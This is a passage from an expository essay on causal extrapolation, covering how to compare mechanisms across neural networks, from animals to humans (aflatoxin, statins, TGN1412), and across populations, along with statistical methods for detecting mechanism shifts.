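More recent work disputes how to read these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that researchers should separate the relations among inputs from the exact distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies disagree partly because they apply criteria of different strength. Two models can give every input the same neighbours but place them at different distances. Enlarging the collection while keeping the number of neighbours at ten also tests finer distances, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found.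 Shi and colleagues also show that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can itself remove a trend, and they consider convergence of the overall geometry an open question.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. Agreement on broad categories seems well supported. But all these measurements compare how networks process inputs when nobody intervenes, which limits their use for transferring causal findings. They give some reason to think that two networks have similar variables. To leave off an S-node, an analyst would also need evidence that the same rules connect those variables in both networks.

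Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, come closer by using interventions. They alter parts of a model that don't matter for a task, producing variants that presumably still solve it the same way. They then check whether the variants' representations resemble the original model's more than a second model's. If this comparison doesn't distinguish the two models, they conclude that the models share an interpretation, without having to specify it.

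One method scores the similarity of two networks' mechanisms from 0 to 1. Researchers calibrated it on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted its members. The sorting designs scored an average of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting designs. The method therefore measures degrees of similarity, and the sorting designs can count as one mechanism or four, depending on the score required.

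Sun and Toneva also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Pairing a Pythia model with a GPT-2 model gave an average score of 0.13, compared with 0.73 for pairs within the Pythia family and 0.92 for pairs within the GPT-2 family. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. Both families do the task, so a finding about the behaviour might carry over between them even though a finding about the circuit would not.

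### One network, many descriptions

A network can have more than one correct description, which makes all these comparisons harder. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 different parts of it that could each do the whole task alone. The neurons in each part could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

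Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. These are toy networks, and larger models might behave differently, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks so to show why.

The problem gets worse if the analyst can translate freely between network and algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, there is a translation that makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. In experiments, they even matched an algorithm for the John-and-Mary task to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and the match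 was perfect on their test of interventions.

The adding programs show how this is possible. Someone could claim that Program 2 also computes a + b by defining that quantity as the intermediate sum plus a minus c, which equals a + b whenever the program runs normally. To "set a + b to 0", they would then set the intermediate sum to c − a. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, that is 2, and the program returns 1 + 2 = 3, exactly as Program 1 did. Every edit to Program 1 now has a counterpart in Program 2. But making the edit requires looking up the inputs and calculating a new value from them each time, so much of the match between the programs comes from the translation.

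Allowing only simple translations is a partial remedy. Sutter and colleagues found that linear translations, which only rotate or reflect the space of neuron values, gave a near-perfect match on this task only once the model had finished training. But according to *Parasite Features* (2026), linear translations can still mislead by combining causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for.

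Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the translation is contrived, since the translation gives control over the network. But they think some such claims explain little. People usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not tried, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help with that. Geiger and colleagues cite work on models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. If a model really uses the algorithm found in it, that algorithm should also predict what the model does when the price is in Turkish lira.

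Evidence from larger language models is mixed on how much differences between circuits matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of tokens. The circuits looked different depending on whether the tokens were rare or common, but circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same methods did detect a difference in networks trained to follow two separate rules. This suggests that the different-looking circuits in the copying task were mostly different samples of one computation.

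By contrast, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task worked on all the other variants in fewer than half of the pairs tested. These results can both be right, because changing how common the tokens are alters a task less than changing its form does. Together they show that a researcher can't assume either outcome. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states that a circuit that preserves a model's performance over a whole task also preserves it on any subset of that task. This is wrong for average accuracy, because a circuit that loses two percentage points overall may lose twenty on a tenth of the prompts.

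Whether two systems count as sharing a mechanism also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The large components recur across examples of a task, but removing them damages unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself. The neurons are specific to a task, but vary from example to example. Large components are therefore too coarse to isolate what is special about the task, and single neurons are too fine to characterise the task as a whole, so Bechtel and Mundale's worry about grain arises even within a single network.

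### Choosing a level

A usable test is to fix the query and then choose the coarsest level of description at which interventions still have matching effects. The query should specify the intervention, the outcome and the range of cases in which the answer has to hold. This makes the task much smaller, because the simpler model at that level only has to be right about the query. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* notes that a simple model can be an abstraction of a detailed one for a single causal effect.

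The analyst then starts with the fewest variables that can express the query and checks whether the intervention has the same effect in both systems. If it does, the analyst stops; otherwise, the analyst splits or adds a variable and tries again. The adding programs match at the first attempt if the query is what happens to the total when a rises by 10. But if the query is what happens when someone sets the intermediate sum to 0, the analyst has to include that sum, and the programs do not match.

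Comparing Los Angeles with a New York with an older population shows why it helps to describe systems at an intermediate level of detail. The average effects differ between the two cities, but people of the same age respond alike in both, so the comparison should be made by age group. Describing every patient's physiology would only add more mechanisms that might differ.

Two precautions follow from the work on neural networks. The analyst should decide in advance how complex a translation to allow, because a flexible enough translation can make almost any two systems match. The analyst should also check the match on cases that were not used to find the translation, and on each kind of case the query covers, because a good average can hide a failure on one kind.

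The test requires intervening in both systems, which is easy when both are programs on the same computer. When investigators can only observe the target, they have to infer from other evidence that interventions in the two systems would have matching effects.

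## Can one learn what differs without already knowing the answer in the target?

Extrapolation is useful only when something prevents investigators from running the experiment in the target. For example, researchers may not feed people a suspected carcinogen to see whether it causes cancer, and a government wants to know what a policy will do before adopting it. The investigator then has to show that the two systems share a mechanism while knowing rather little about the target.

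### The extrapolator's circle

In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (1995), the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks used this difficulty to argue against relying on animal experiments. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. A result in animals shows what would happen in people only if no difference between them matters to the result.
2. Researchers cannot take this for granted, even if the animals are close relatives or their organs do the same job as ours.
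3. Researchers can be confident of it only if they know the causal mechanism in detail in both animals and people.
4. Anyone who knows the human mechanism in that much detail already knows most of what the animals were supposed to reveal.

So the animal experiment adds little.

The evidence for the second premise is good. Air flows through a bird's lungs in one direction and in and out of a mammal's, yet both supply the blood with oxygen. People and pigs dispose of phenol mainly by different chemical reactions. Rats and mice are close relatives, but only 70% of the chemicals tested for causing cancer gave the same result in both.

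The first premise is too strong. A trial's finding can carry over between Los Angeles and New York even if New Yorkers are older, as long as the analyst can reweight for age. But the analyst still has to know which differences exist, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise. LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, defend that premise by saying that nobody knows whether a relevant difference exists until someone has tested people.

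The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Someone who extrapolates has to explain how we could know that source and target are alike in the ways that matter "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target". Steel treats this as a challenge to meet, not as a refutation of extrapolation.

The third premise is false as a general rule, because one can know that two mechanisms are the same without knowing what they do. For example, someone with two copies of a computer program can compare the files character by character without understanding the code. If the files match, running one copy shows what the other would do.

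Natural systems are rarely exact copies of each other, but those related by common descent come closest. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* explains that if a trait is widespread in a group of species, their common ancestor probably had it, so another of its descendants probably has it too. This inference works best for the components of a mechanism. For example, yeast shares much of the chemical pathway by which people make cholesterol. The inference works less well for the response of a whole body, which depends on how the components interact. To predict that response, investigators usually need some evidence from the target as well.

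### Where the S-nodes come from

Analysts draw selection diagrams from background theory, expert judgement and whatever they can observe in the target. Huitfeldt and colleagues advise keeping every path from population to outcome that analysts cannot rule out using expert knowledge or the order of events.

Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, draw such a diagram for a hypothetical trial loosely based on FINGER, a real Finnish trial. The hypothetical trial finds that a programme of lifestyle changes slows mental decline in older Finns, and the question is what it would have found in the United States. The diagram has two S-nodes, one on high blood pressure and one on the gene variant APOE-ε4, because each may be more common in one country than in the other.

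In their invented equations, the programme cuts the risk of decline by 40 percentage points in people with high blood pressure and by 0.1 points in everyone else. The gene affects the risk of decline but not how much the programme reduces it, so an analyst who wants only the reduction can ignore the gene. The average reduction is about 20 points if half the target population has high blood pressure, and about 10 points if a quarter does.

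Mehrotra and colleagues can leave the S-node off mental decline itself because they wrote the equations, but researchers with a real trial have to justify that omission. Rosenberg, Ngandu and colleagues report in *Multidomain lifestyle intervention benefits a large elderly population* that the Finnish programme helped participants regardless of their characteristics at the start. This suggests that a different mix of people would not change the result much, but it cannot show that an American responds like a Finn with the same characteristics. According to HCPLive's *Multidomain Lifestyle Interventions Improve Older Adult Brain Health*, researchers wanted confirmation in varied groups in other countries, and a US team ran a new trial, U.S. POINTER. The team measured the effect in the target, so it did not first need to know which mechanisms differ.

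Studying the source can at least narrow down what researchers need to find out about the target. In simulations, Mehrotra and colleagues found that adjusting for variables that differed between populations but had no effect on the outcome made estimates less accurate. Adjusting for causes of the outcome made estimates more precise, even if those causes did not differ. They therefore advise researchers to start with the factors that affect the outcome in the source, where they can be studied, rather than with the most visible differences between the populations. This approach will miss any factor that affects the outcome only in the target.

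### Tracing aflatoxin from the liver to the tumour

Steel proposes comparative process tracing as a way out of the circle. Researchers first work out, stage by stage, how the cause produces its effect in the source, then compare source and target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on food. Trott reviews Steel's book and quotes the example at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

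Aflatoxin causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. Liver cancer is more common among people exposed to aflatoxin. However, Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that the same populations had high rates of hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer. Since a trial in people would be unethical, researchers needed to know whether people are more like rats or more like mice.

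They compared what happens to the poison inside the body. In all three species, enzymes first convert it into another substance, and they do this fastest in mice. A second set of enzymes then makes that substance harmless, and these work extremely well in mice but poorly in rats and people. Someone who compared only the first step might have expected mice to be in the most danger.

In rats, the substance that remains binds to guanine, one of the four DNA bases, in liver DNA. The damaged cells acquire an unusual number of mutations in which a different pair of bases replaces a pair containing guanine. Researchers saw these mutations in living rats and in several kinds of cultured cells, including human ones. They also found them in activated oncogenes, which are genes that drive tumours, in exposed rats but not in unexposed ones. Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide to people.

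This conclusion applies to aflatoxin, not to rats in general. LaFollette and Shanks cite a test in which rats developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that probably do not cause it in people, so a researcher who always trusted rats would have raised many false alarms.

### Why a late stage can stand in for earlier ones

Steel's method would be of little use if researchers had to compare every stage. They can skip the earlier stages if the cause can affect the outcome only through a later one, which Steel calls a bottleneck. Suppose that aflatoxin can cause cancer only by damaging DNA. Differences between rats and people in the earlier steps then matter only if they change the damage, so researchers can skip those steps if they find that exposure damages human DNA as it does rat DNA.

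The same reasoning underlies the formula for a biological marker that lies between treatment and outcome. With c for exposure, e for DNA damage, y for cancer and an asterisk for people,

P\*(y|do(c)) = Σ_e P(y|do(c), e) P\*(e|do(c))

The first factor comes from rats and the second from people. In an invented example, half the rats with DNA damage develop tumours and none of the others do. If exposure damages DNA in 40% of people, 20% of those exposed should develop tumours, whatever happened in their livers before the damage. In a selection diagram, every stage up to and including the damage could have an S-node.

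The formula assumes that DNA damage leads to tumours at the same rate in rats and people, and that no hidden factor affects both the damage and the tumours. Those are large assumptions for species with such different lifespans.

Steel himself claims only that a cause has a positive effect in the target, not how large that effect is. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, sets out Steel's conditions for this inference. The cause must have a positive effect in the source, its pathways there must not have opposing effects, and at least some members of the target population must have the mechanism intact. The method can therefore support the claim that aflatoxin causes some cancers in people, but not an estimate of how many.

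### Four problems with knowledge of mechanisms

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) doubt that knowledge of mechanisms can often justify carrying a finding from one system to another. They raise four problems with using it this way in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*.

Such knowledge is often incomplete. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats are a warning sign, and doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress them, believing this would prevent sudden deaths. In a trial, 4.5% of the patients who took either of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or a disturbed heart rhythm, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had seemed to affect survival only by suppressing extra heartbeats, but they also affected it in a way that doctors had not suspected.

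This is a serious problem for Steel, because a researcher has to know that no route goes around the bottleneck. But the heart drugs are not quite a case of failed extrapolation. Extrapolation starts from an effect that someone has already measured in the source, but doctors had inferred the drugs' benefit from a mechanism without first observing that benefit anywhere. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* replies to Howick and colleagues along these lines.

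The same work describes a case that fits the objection better. TGN1412 is an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in people and the test monkeys, and the monkeys tolerated the drug. Six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys, and suffered a cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction. Later research suggested that the cells responsible for the reaction carry CD28 in people but not in monkeys, so the researchers had matched the receptor correctly but missed a difference in which cells carry it.

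The second problem is that researchers usually learn about mechanisms under controlled laboratory conditions, so they have to extrapolate that knowledge too. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort stimulates enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. But in a clinical study it did not lower levels of certain steroids, perhaps because the body compensated. The same worry applies to evidence about aflatoxin from human cells in a dish. Steel has replaced a single inference from rats to people with several smaller ones, and he still needs to justify each of them.

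Howick and colleagues also object that mechanisms can behave paradoxically, as when epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures. Such cases show that a mechanism doesn't always turn the same input into the same output, but extrapolation doesn't require that it does. If a drug prevents seizures in most patients and provokes them in a few, the result can still carry over to a population in which the same proportions react each way. The difficulty is finding out whether the proportions are the same.

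Their last objection is that comparative process tracing still requires already knowing the answer in the target. Steel knows from studies of people that they and rodents initially process aflatoxin in a similar way, and Howick and colleagues say that the rodent study then becomes redundant. This does not follow, because the human studies showed what people's enzymes do to the poison, whereas the rat study showed that a body that processes it this way gets tumours. Howick and colleagues themselves complain that some of the human evidence came from blood samples in a laboratory and involved no clinical outcomes, so that evidence cannot have made the rat study unnecessary.

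Human data, animal experiments and a comparison of mechanisms can be persuasive together even if each is weak alone. The raised rate of liver cancer in exposed people might have been due to hepatitis. The rat experiments make it less likely that hepatitis is the whole explanation, and the stages of the mechanism that rats and humans share give a reason to think the rat results are relevant to people.

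### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright approaches the problem through what she calls support factors, the other conditions a cause needs to produce its effect. A lit match starts a fire only if there is oxygen and something to burn. To predict whether an intervention will work somewhere new, one has to know which support factors it needs and whether the new place has them.

Howick and colleagues discuss her best-known example. A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, gave mothers and young children extra food, health care and advice. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged six to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Children's bodies presumably use food in the same way in both places, but families in Bangladesh often gave the food to other members or used it to replace what the child would have eaten anyway. The programme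 taught mothers, but men did the shopping and, in many households, a mother-in-law ran the kitchen.

Here an investigator could escape the circle quite easily, by finding out who buys the food in a village without running a nutrition programme there. If a selection diagram included a variable for the mother's control over food, that variable would have an S-node, and the analyst could correct for the difference or at least expect a smaller effect.

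The drawback is that someone has to think of the variable. No study in a place where mothers always control the food will reveal that the programme depends on this. Howick and colleagues note that people explained the failure in Bangladesh only afterwards. They also imagine consultants who spot the problem, deliver the food directly to mothers and so provoke resentment and abuse at home. That is a fair warning about redesigning programmes, but it does not show that the consultants would have been wrong to doubt the original plan. The redesigned programme is a new intervention, which nobody had tested in Tamil Nadu either.

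Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms can give such warnings. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and doctors already knew that frail old people have weaker livers. Partial knowledge is generally more useful for stopping an extrapolation than for justifying one, because a single known difference is enough to cast doubt on it, whereas justifying it requires some assurance about every mechanism that matters.

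### Three levels of difference

Khosrowi's 2019 paper distinguishes three ways populations can differ, some of which are harder to discover than others. The examples here concern schools.

| Level | Example | In a selection diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of a variable | One country has better teachers, and smaller classes help more when teachers are good | S-node on teacher quality |
| Parameter | Extra lessons increase the benefit of schooling in one country and reduce it in the other | S-node on pupils' results |
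| Structure | Class size affects results in one country but not in the other | S-node on pupils' results |

A survey is often enough to detect a difference in distribution, and applied work mostly deals with differences of this kind. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) notes that the usual methods for clinical trials address only differences in the prevalence of traits that change the effect of treatment.

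Reweighting for such a trait can make the prediction worse if a parameter also differs. In Khosrowi's model, the effect of one more unit of schooling is b + gW, where W is the amount of extra lessons and g is how much each lesson changes the effect. Suppose b is 4 in both countries and g is 1 in the source. With two extra lessons, one more unit of schooling there raises results by 6 points. The target has three extra lessons, so the analyst predicts 7. But if classmates look down on pupils who need extra lessons, g might be −1 in the target, and the effect would be 1 point. The unadjusted prediction of 6 would also be badly wrong, but closer than 7.

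Ideally, one would learn g in the target by varying both schooling and extra lessons there. But that experiment would directly reveal the effect of schooling in the target, so there would be no need to carry the finding over from another system. Observational data can sometimes provide an estimate of g instead, but only under further assumptions about confounding.

Khosrowi's point holds up well against anyone who reweights without asking about the other levels. It is weaker against selection diagrams, because the S-node on pupils' results would have blocked the calculation. But the diagram prevents the mistake only if analysts know enough to suspect a difference, or are cautious enough to add an S-node wherever they are unsure.

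### Interventions that nobody has tried

The aflatoxin problem was easier than many because people had already eaten the poison and some already had liver cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin was responsible, alone or together with hepatitis B. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation because the effect has already occurred and researchers are attributing it to a cause. In predictive extrapolation, they want to know what an intervention will do where nobody has tried it. He argues that comparative process tracing helps much less with prediction, at least for researchers who rely on observational statistics.

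His example is free bed nets treated with insecticide, which reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds. In some places people use the nets for fishing. Before anyone hands out nets in a new region, no resident has one or has hung one up. Because neither having a net nor hanging one varies, the data can't show whether people who receive nets hang them up, or whether hung nets prevent malaria there.

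This is correct about passive observation, but researchers can often experiment on parts of the target. Khosrowi himself suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents and local experts what people would do with a free net. People may misjudge or misreport their future behaviour, and their answers will not give the size of the effect. Still, a fisherman who says he would fish with the net provides useful evidence before any nets are distributed.

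In the discovery of statins, which lower cholesterol, partial knowledge helped researchers predict which species would respond to a drug. According to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, the first statin had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company nearly abandoned it. The biochemist Akira Endo and his colleagues then found that a rat's liver responds by making more of the enzyme the drug blocks, which cancels the effect. They inferred that the drug should work in species that do not compensate this way. It did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys, which made a human trial worth attempting.

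So the rat is a good guide to aflatoxin but a bad one to statins. Researchers learned this in both cases by comparing a stage of the process, without knowing the final effect in people. The statin work gave them enough confidence to run a trial, but they still needed the trial to know whether patients would benefit.

### When knowledge of the target displaces the source

Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, restates the circle as a matter of degree and calls it the extrapolator's bind. The more one learns about the target, the less the source may contribute to the conclusion, until it contributes nothing. He says earlier versions treated the circle as all or nothing, but LaFollette and Shanks had already written that one would know "most of" what the animal was meant to reveal.

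Khosrowi holds that a successful extrapolation must answer the question asked, be adequately justified, be accurate, and leave the source evidence relevant. Evidence is relevant if a different source result would have changed the conclusion or how confident one should be in it. These aims conflict because a more precise prediction requires more knowledge of the target, which tends to make the source evidence less relevant. He suspects that Bareinboim and Pearl's selection diagrams often require so much knowledge that an analyst who had it could work out the effect without the source.

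His own test of relevance suggests that this worry is overstated. In the example where New Yorkers are older than Angelenos, the only information taken from New York is its share of old people. If the Los Angeles trial had found no effect at any age, the predicted effect in New York would have been zero instead of 24 points, so all the information about how strongly people respond comes from the Los Angeles trial. The aflatoxin case also passes the test, because the studies of human cells would have been much less alarming if rats with the same DNA damage had stayed healthy.

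The problem is worse when the evidence that two mechanisms match comes from watching both of them produce the outcome. If a pilot project in the target measures the final effect, the source study may add little. But the decision-maker still has the answer, and has lost only the cost of the source study. The risk of redundancy is a reason to think twice before paying for that study, but it doesn't make the conclusion less trustworthy.

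Partial knowledge therefore escapes the claim that similarity can never be established in advance. It also escapes the charge of redundancy whenever the source supplies a step that nobody can observe in the target, as the rats did. The price is usually a modest conclusion, such as that an exposure does some harm, plus an assumption about the unobserved step. Someone who wants the exact size of the effect of an untried intervention has to know that every relevant influence is equally strong in both systems, and it is rare to have grounds for that without some experiment in the target. (Whether one can do without knowledge of mechanisms altogether is a separate question.)

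### What the method needs from earlier research

Trott read Steel's book because he thinks many problems in research on language models are problems of extrapolation. He observes that cognitive scientists often discuss using these models as "model organisms" for the human mind, but pay much less attention to which conclusions this would support. He recommends working through particular cases with the circle in mind. He concludes from the book that many extrapolations in biology and social science, perhaps most, are premature.

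Comparing stages should be easier in a neural network than in a person, since anyone with access to the weights can alter an intermediate stage and observe the result. But Steel's method also requires some idea of where differences are likely. Aflatoxin researchers knew to look at metabolism because toxicologists had already seen many species process the same chemicals differently, often with different results. Anyone comparing a language model with a person, or a small network with a large one, needs a similar record of which stages tend to differ and which differences have mattered.

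## Can statistical methods find the mechanisms that differ?

Comparative process tracing works only if someone already has an idea of where to look for differences. Statisticians and computer scientists have tried to find the differences from data instead. They start with records of the same variables in both settings. If those records include every common cause, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

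P(x_1, ..., x_n) = Π_i P(x_i|pa_i)

Each factor describes how one variable depends on its direct causes. A variable needs an S-node if its factor differs between source and target.

The comparison has to take a variable's causes into account because changes spread downstream. For example, recovery rates in New York may differ from those in Los Angeles only because New Yorkers are older. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, study a practical version of this problem, finding which component of a failing computer system has changed. They simulated systems of ten variables in which a variable whose mechanism was unchanged often shifted more than one whose mechanism had changed. Two methods that rank variables by the size of their overall shift put exactly the variables with changed mechanisms at the top in only 14% of trials.

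### An algorithm that needs no diagram

Chen, Bello and colleagues (2023), in *iSCAN*, compare mechanisms without first working out the causal diagram. They assume that each variable is a nonlinear function of its direct causes plus random noise that follows a bell curve:

x_j = f_j(pa_j) + n_j

The algorithm starts from leaves, the variables that cause no others in the data. If x_j is a leaf, it enters the logarithm of the probability density only through the term −(x_j − f_j(pa_j))²/2σ_j², where σ_j² is the variance of the noise. The second derivative of the log density with respect to x_j is therefore −1/σ_j² at every data point. A variable that causes others also appears inside their functions, so the second derivative with respect to it varies from point to point.

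1. Estimate the second derivative for every variable in each setting separately. A variable for which it is constant in every setting is a leaf.
2. Pool the data from all settings and estimate the leaf's second derivative again. If the leaf's mechanism is the same everywhere, the result is still constant. If the mechanism differs, the pooled data mix bell curves with different centres or widths, and the second derivative varies.
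3. Flag the leaf if its second derivative varies in the pooled data. Then delete the leaf, which turns at least one other variable into a leaf, and repeat.

Chen and colleagues prove that the test in the second step is correct if the distributions are known exactly. With real data, the estimate always varies a little, so the user has to choose a threshold. In simulations with 500 data points per setting and 10 to 50 variables, a fifth of which had changed mechanisms, the algorithm was more accurate than six alternatives. On data from ovarian cancer patients, it singled out two genes, BIRC3 and PRKAR2B, that an earlier method for linear systems had also found. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows the full list of mechanisms that differ in those patients.

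The method fails if the functions are linear, because the second derivative is then constant for every variable and can't distinguish leaves from other variables. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two measured ones.

### Variables that nobody measured

Sometimes the variables of interest are unmeasured, as when a questionnaire records answers but not the personality traits behind them. Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to such cases in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations*. They assume that the hidden variables influence one another linearly and that each measured variable is a weighted sum of the hidden ones, with the same weights in every setting.

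Chen and colleagues first apply independent component analysis, which separates a mixture into its independent sources. It recovers the random noise behind each hidden variable, but the order and signs are arbitrary. To match the noise terms across settings, they assume that each has a distinct distribution that is the same in every setting, and that at most one follows a bell curve. They then compare the coefficients that link each noise term to the measured variables. A hidden variable's mechanism is unchanged exactly when these coefficients match across settings, apart from a possible change of sign. They prove that this method identifies every changed mechanism, however many there are, from as few as two settings.

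The proof assumes unlimited data. In simulations with a million data points per setting, the method made no errors with ten hidden variables. With 40, its F1 score fell to between 0.54 and 0.67, where 1 means no missed changes or false alarms. The simulations also replaced causal weights no greater than 1 with weights of 6 to 8, and smaller changes would probably be harder to find.

The researchers also tried the method on almost 20,000 people's answers to a 50-question personality questionnaire. They assumed five hidden traits and named each one by checking which answers changed when they removed its noise. Between men and women, the difference scores for neuroticism and extraversion were about 0.63, and the other three were below 0.08. Between Americans and Britons, no score exceeded 0.30. Using a threshold of 0.5, they concluded that two mechanisms differ between the sexes and none between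 the countries, which they say fits the psychological literature.

The first conclusion looks robust, but the second depends on the threshold. In their simulations with ten or fewer hidden variables, they had used a threshold of 0.2, which would have flagged two traits as different between the countries. They raised it to allow for noise in real data. The analysis also assumes that a given level of a trait produces the same answers in every group.

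### When an unchanged mechanism looks changed

Hidden common causes are a more serious problem than noisy data. In the invented town, a helpful drug looks harmful because old people seek treatment more often. A second town has the same mix of ages and the same response to the drug at each age, but there the young seek treatment more often. Neither town records anyone's age.

| | First town | Second town |
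|---|---|---|
| Young people who take the drug | 20% | 80% |
| Old people who take the drug | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery among those who take it | 58% | 82% |
| Recovery among the rest | 72% | 48% |
| Recovery if everyone took it | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery if nobody took it | 60% | 60% |

An algorithm that compares recovery given treatment in the two towns will flag recovery, although its mechanism is the same in both. Only the choice of treatment differs, and a trial result needs no correction for that. The false alarm would lead the analyst to discard a trial result that applies to the second town as it stands, because no transport formula exists when there is an S-node on recovery and a hidden common cause of treatment and recovery.

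Sometimes the data can still show that the outcome's mechanism has changed. Suppose that 60% of each town takes the drug, and that everyone who takes it recovers in the first town and no one who takes it recovers in the second. Then at least 60% of the first town would recover if given the drug, and at least 60% of the second would not. If both towns had the same mix of responses, these two shares would add up to 100%. They add up to at least 120%, so the mechanism for recovery must differ. For the towns in the table, no such sum exceeds 62%, and both explanations remain possible.

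Rahman and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method that allows any number of hidden common causes. For each variable, they train a pair of neural networks to imitate the two settings. The two networks must share that variable's mechanism but may differ in all the others. If no such pair can reproduce both data sets, the variable's mechanism must have changed. If some pair can, the mechanism may or may not have changed. So the method can prove that a variable needs an S-node, but not that an analyst may leave one off, and the missing S-nodes are what justify carrying a finding over.

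The method works well for finding faults. Rahman and colleagues tested it on a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal diagram is known. When they hid the variable that had changed, the method ranked exactly the right variables at the top in about 85% of cases, compared with 73% for the best alternative. This score assumes the user knows how many variables to take from the top of the list. The guarantee also holds only if the causal diagram is correct. In one set of simulations, deleting half of the diagram's arrows and half of its hidden common causes lowered the success rate from about 88% to 76%.

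Assuming no hidden common causes avoids these difficulties, but it also removes much of the need for transport. To test whether the outcome's mechanism differs, an analyst needs target records of both treatment and outcome. Under that assumption, the analyst can estimate the effect from those records alone, and the source experiment only makes the estimate more precise. If nobody in the target has had the treatment, as with the bed nets, the analyst has no treated cases to compare.

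### The assumption that few mechanisms change

Many methods in this field add an assumption about how settings differ. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) calls it the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which states that small changes in a distribution "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously".

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) shows how this helps to recover the direction of cause and effect. In the example where New York is older than Los Angeles and language skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, only the age distribution changes. An analyst who wrongly thought that skill determines age would find two changes from Los Angeles to New York. The share of highly skilled people rises from 50% to 62%, and the share of old people among them rises from 80%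 to 90%. The correct direction therefore requires fewer changes. If skill also came to depend on age differently, both directions would require two changes, and comparing them would not reveal which is correct. For larger systems, Perry and colleagues count the changes between every pair of settings. They prove that the true diagram very probably has the lowest count if there are enough settings and few mechanisms change between them. The proof again assumes that no setting has hidden common causes.

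Sparse change can also help expose hidden common causes. If mechanisms change rarely and independently, two variables whose mechanisms keep appearing to change in the same settings probably share a hidden cause. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, tested this idea on measurements of eleven signalling molecules in human immune cells under various interventions. When they deleted one molecule, PKC, from the data, their algorithm correctly detected hidden confounding and identified three of the four molecules that PKC directly affects. It also identified two others, which may be correct according to a different published diagram. Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, also measure how strong the confounding is. In their simulations with ten variables, about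 a third of the pairs they reported as confounded were not.

These methods need many settings. In their simulations, Nanavati and colleagues used twice as many settings as variables. Someone carrying a finding from one source to one target has only two settings, so it matters which parts of the system change. In *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025) study a treatment and an outcome with a hidden common cause. If the treatment's effect is the same in every setting and only one other part of the system varies, they can estimate the effect without an experiment, under certain conditions. If the noise distributions of both the hidden cause and the treatment vary, they prove that this is impossible.

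Sparse change is a reasonable assumption when the settings are one system under different interventions, such as cells from the same culture treated with different drugs. It is much less plausible for systems with different origins. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) uses a softer version, which treats few changes as likely in advance but allows the data to outweigh that expectation. Someone still has to decide how strong the expectation should be.

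### Transport without a known diagram

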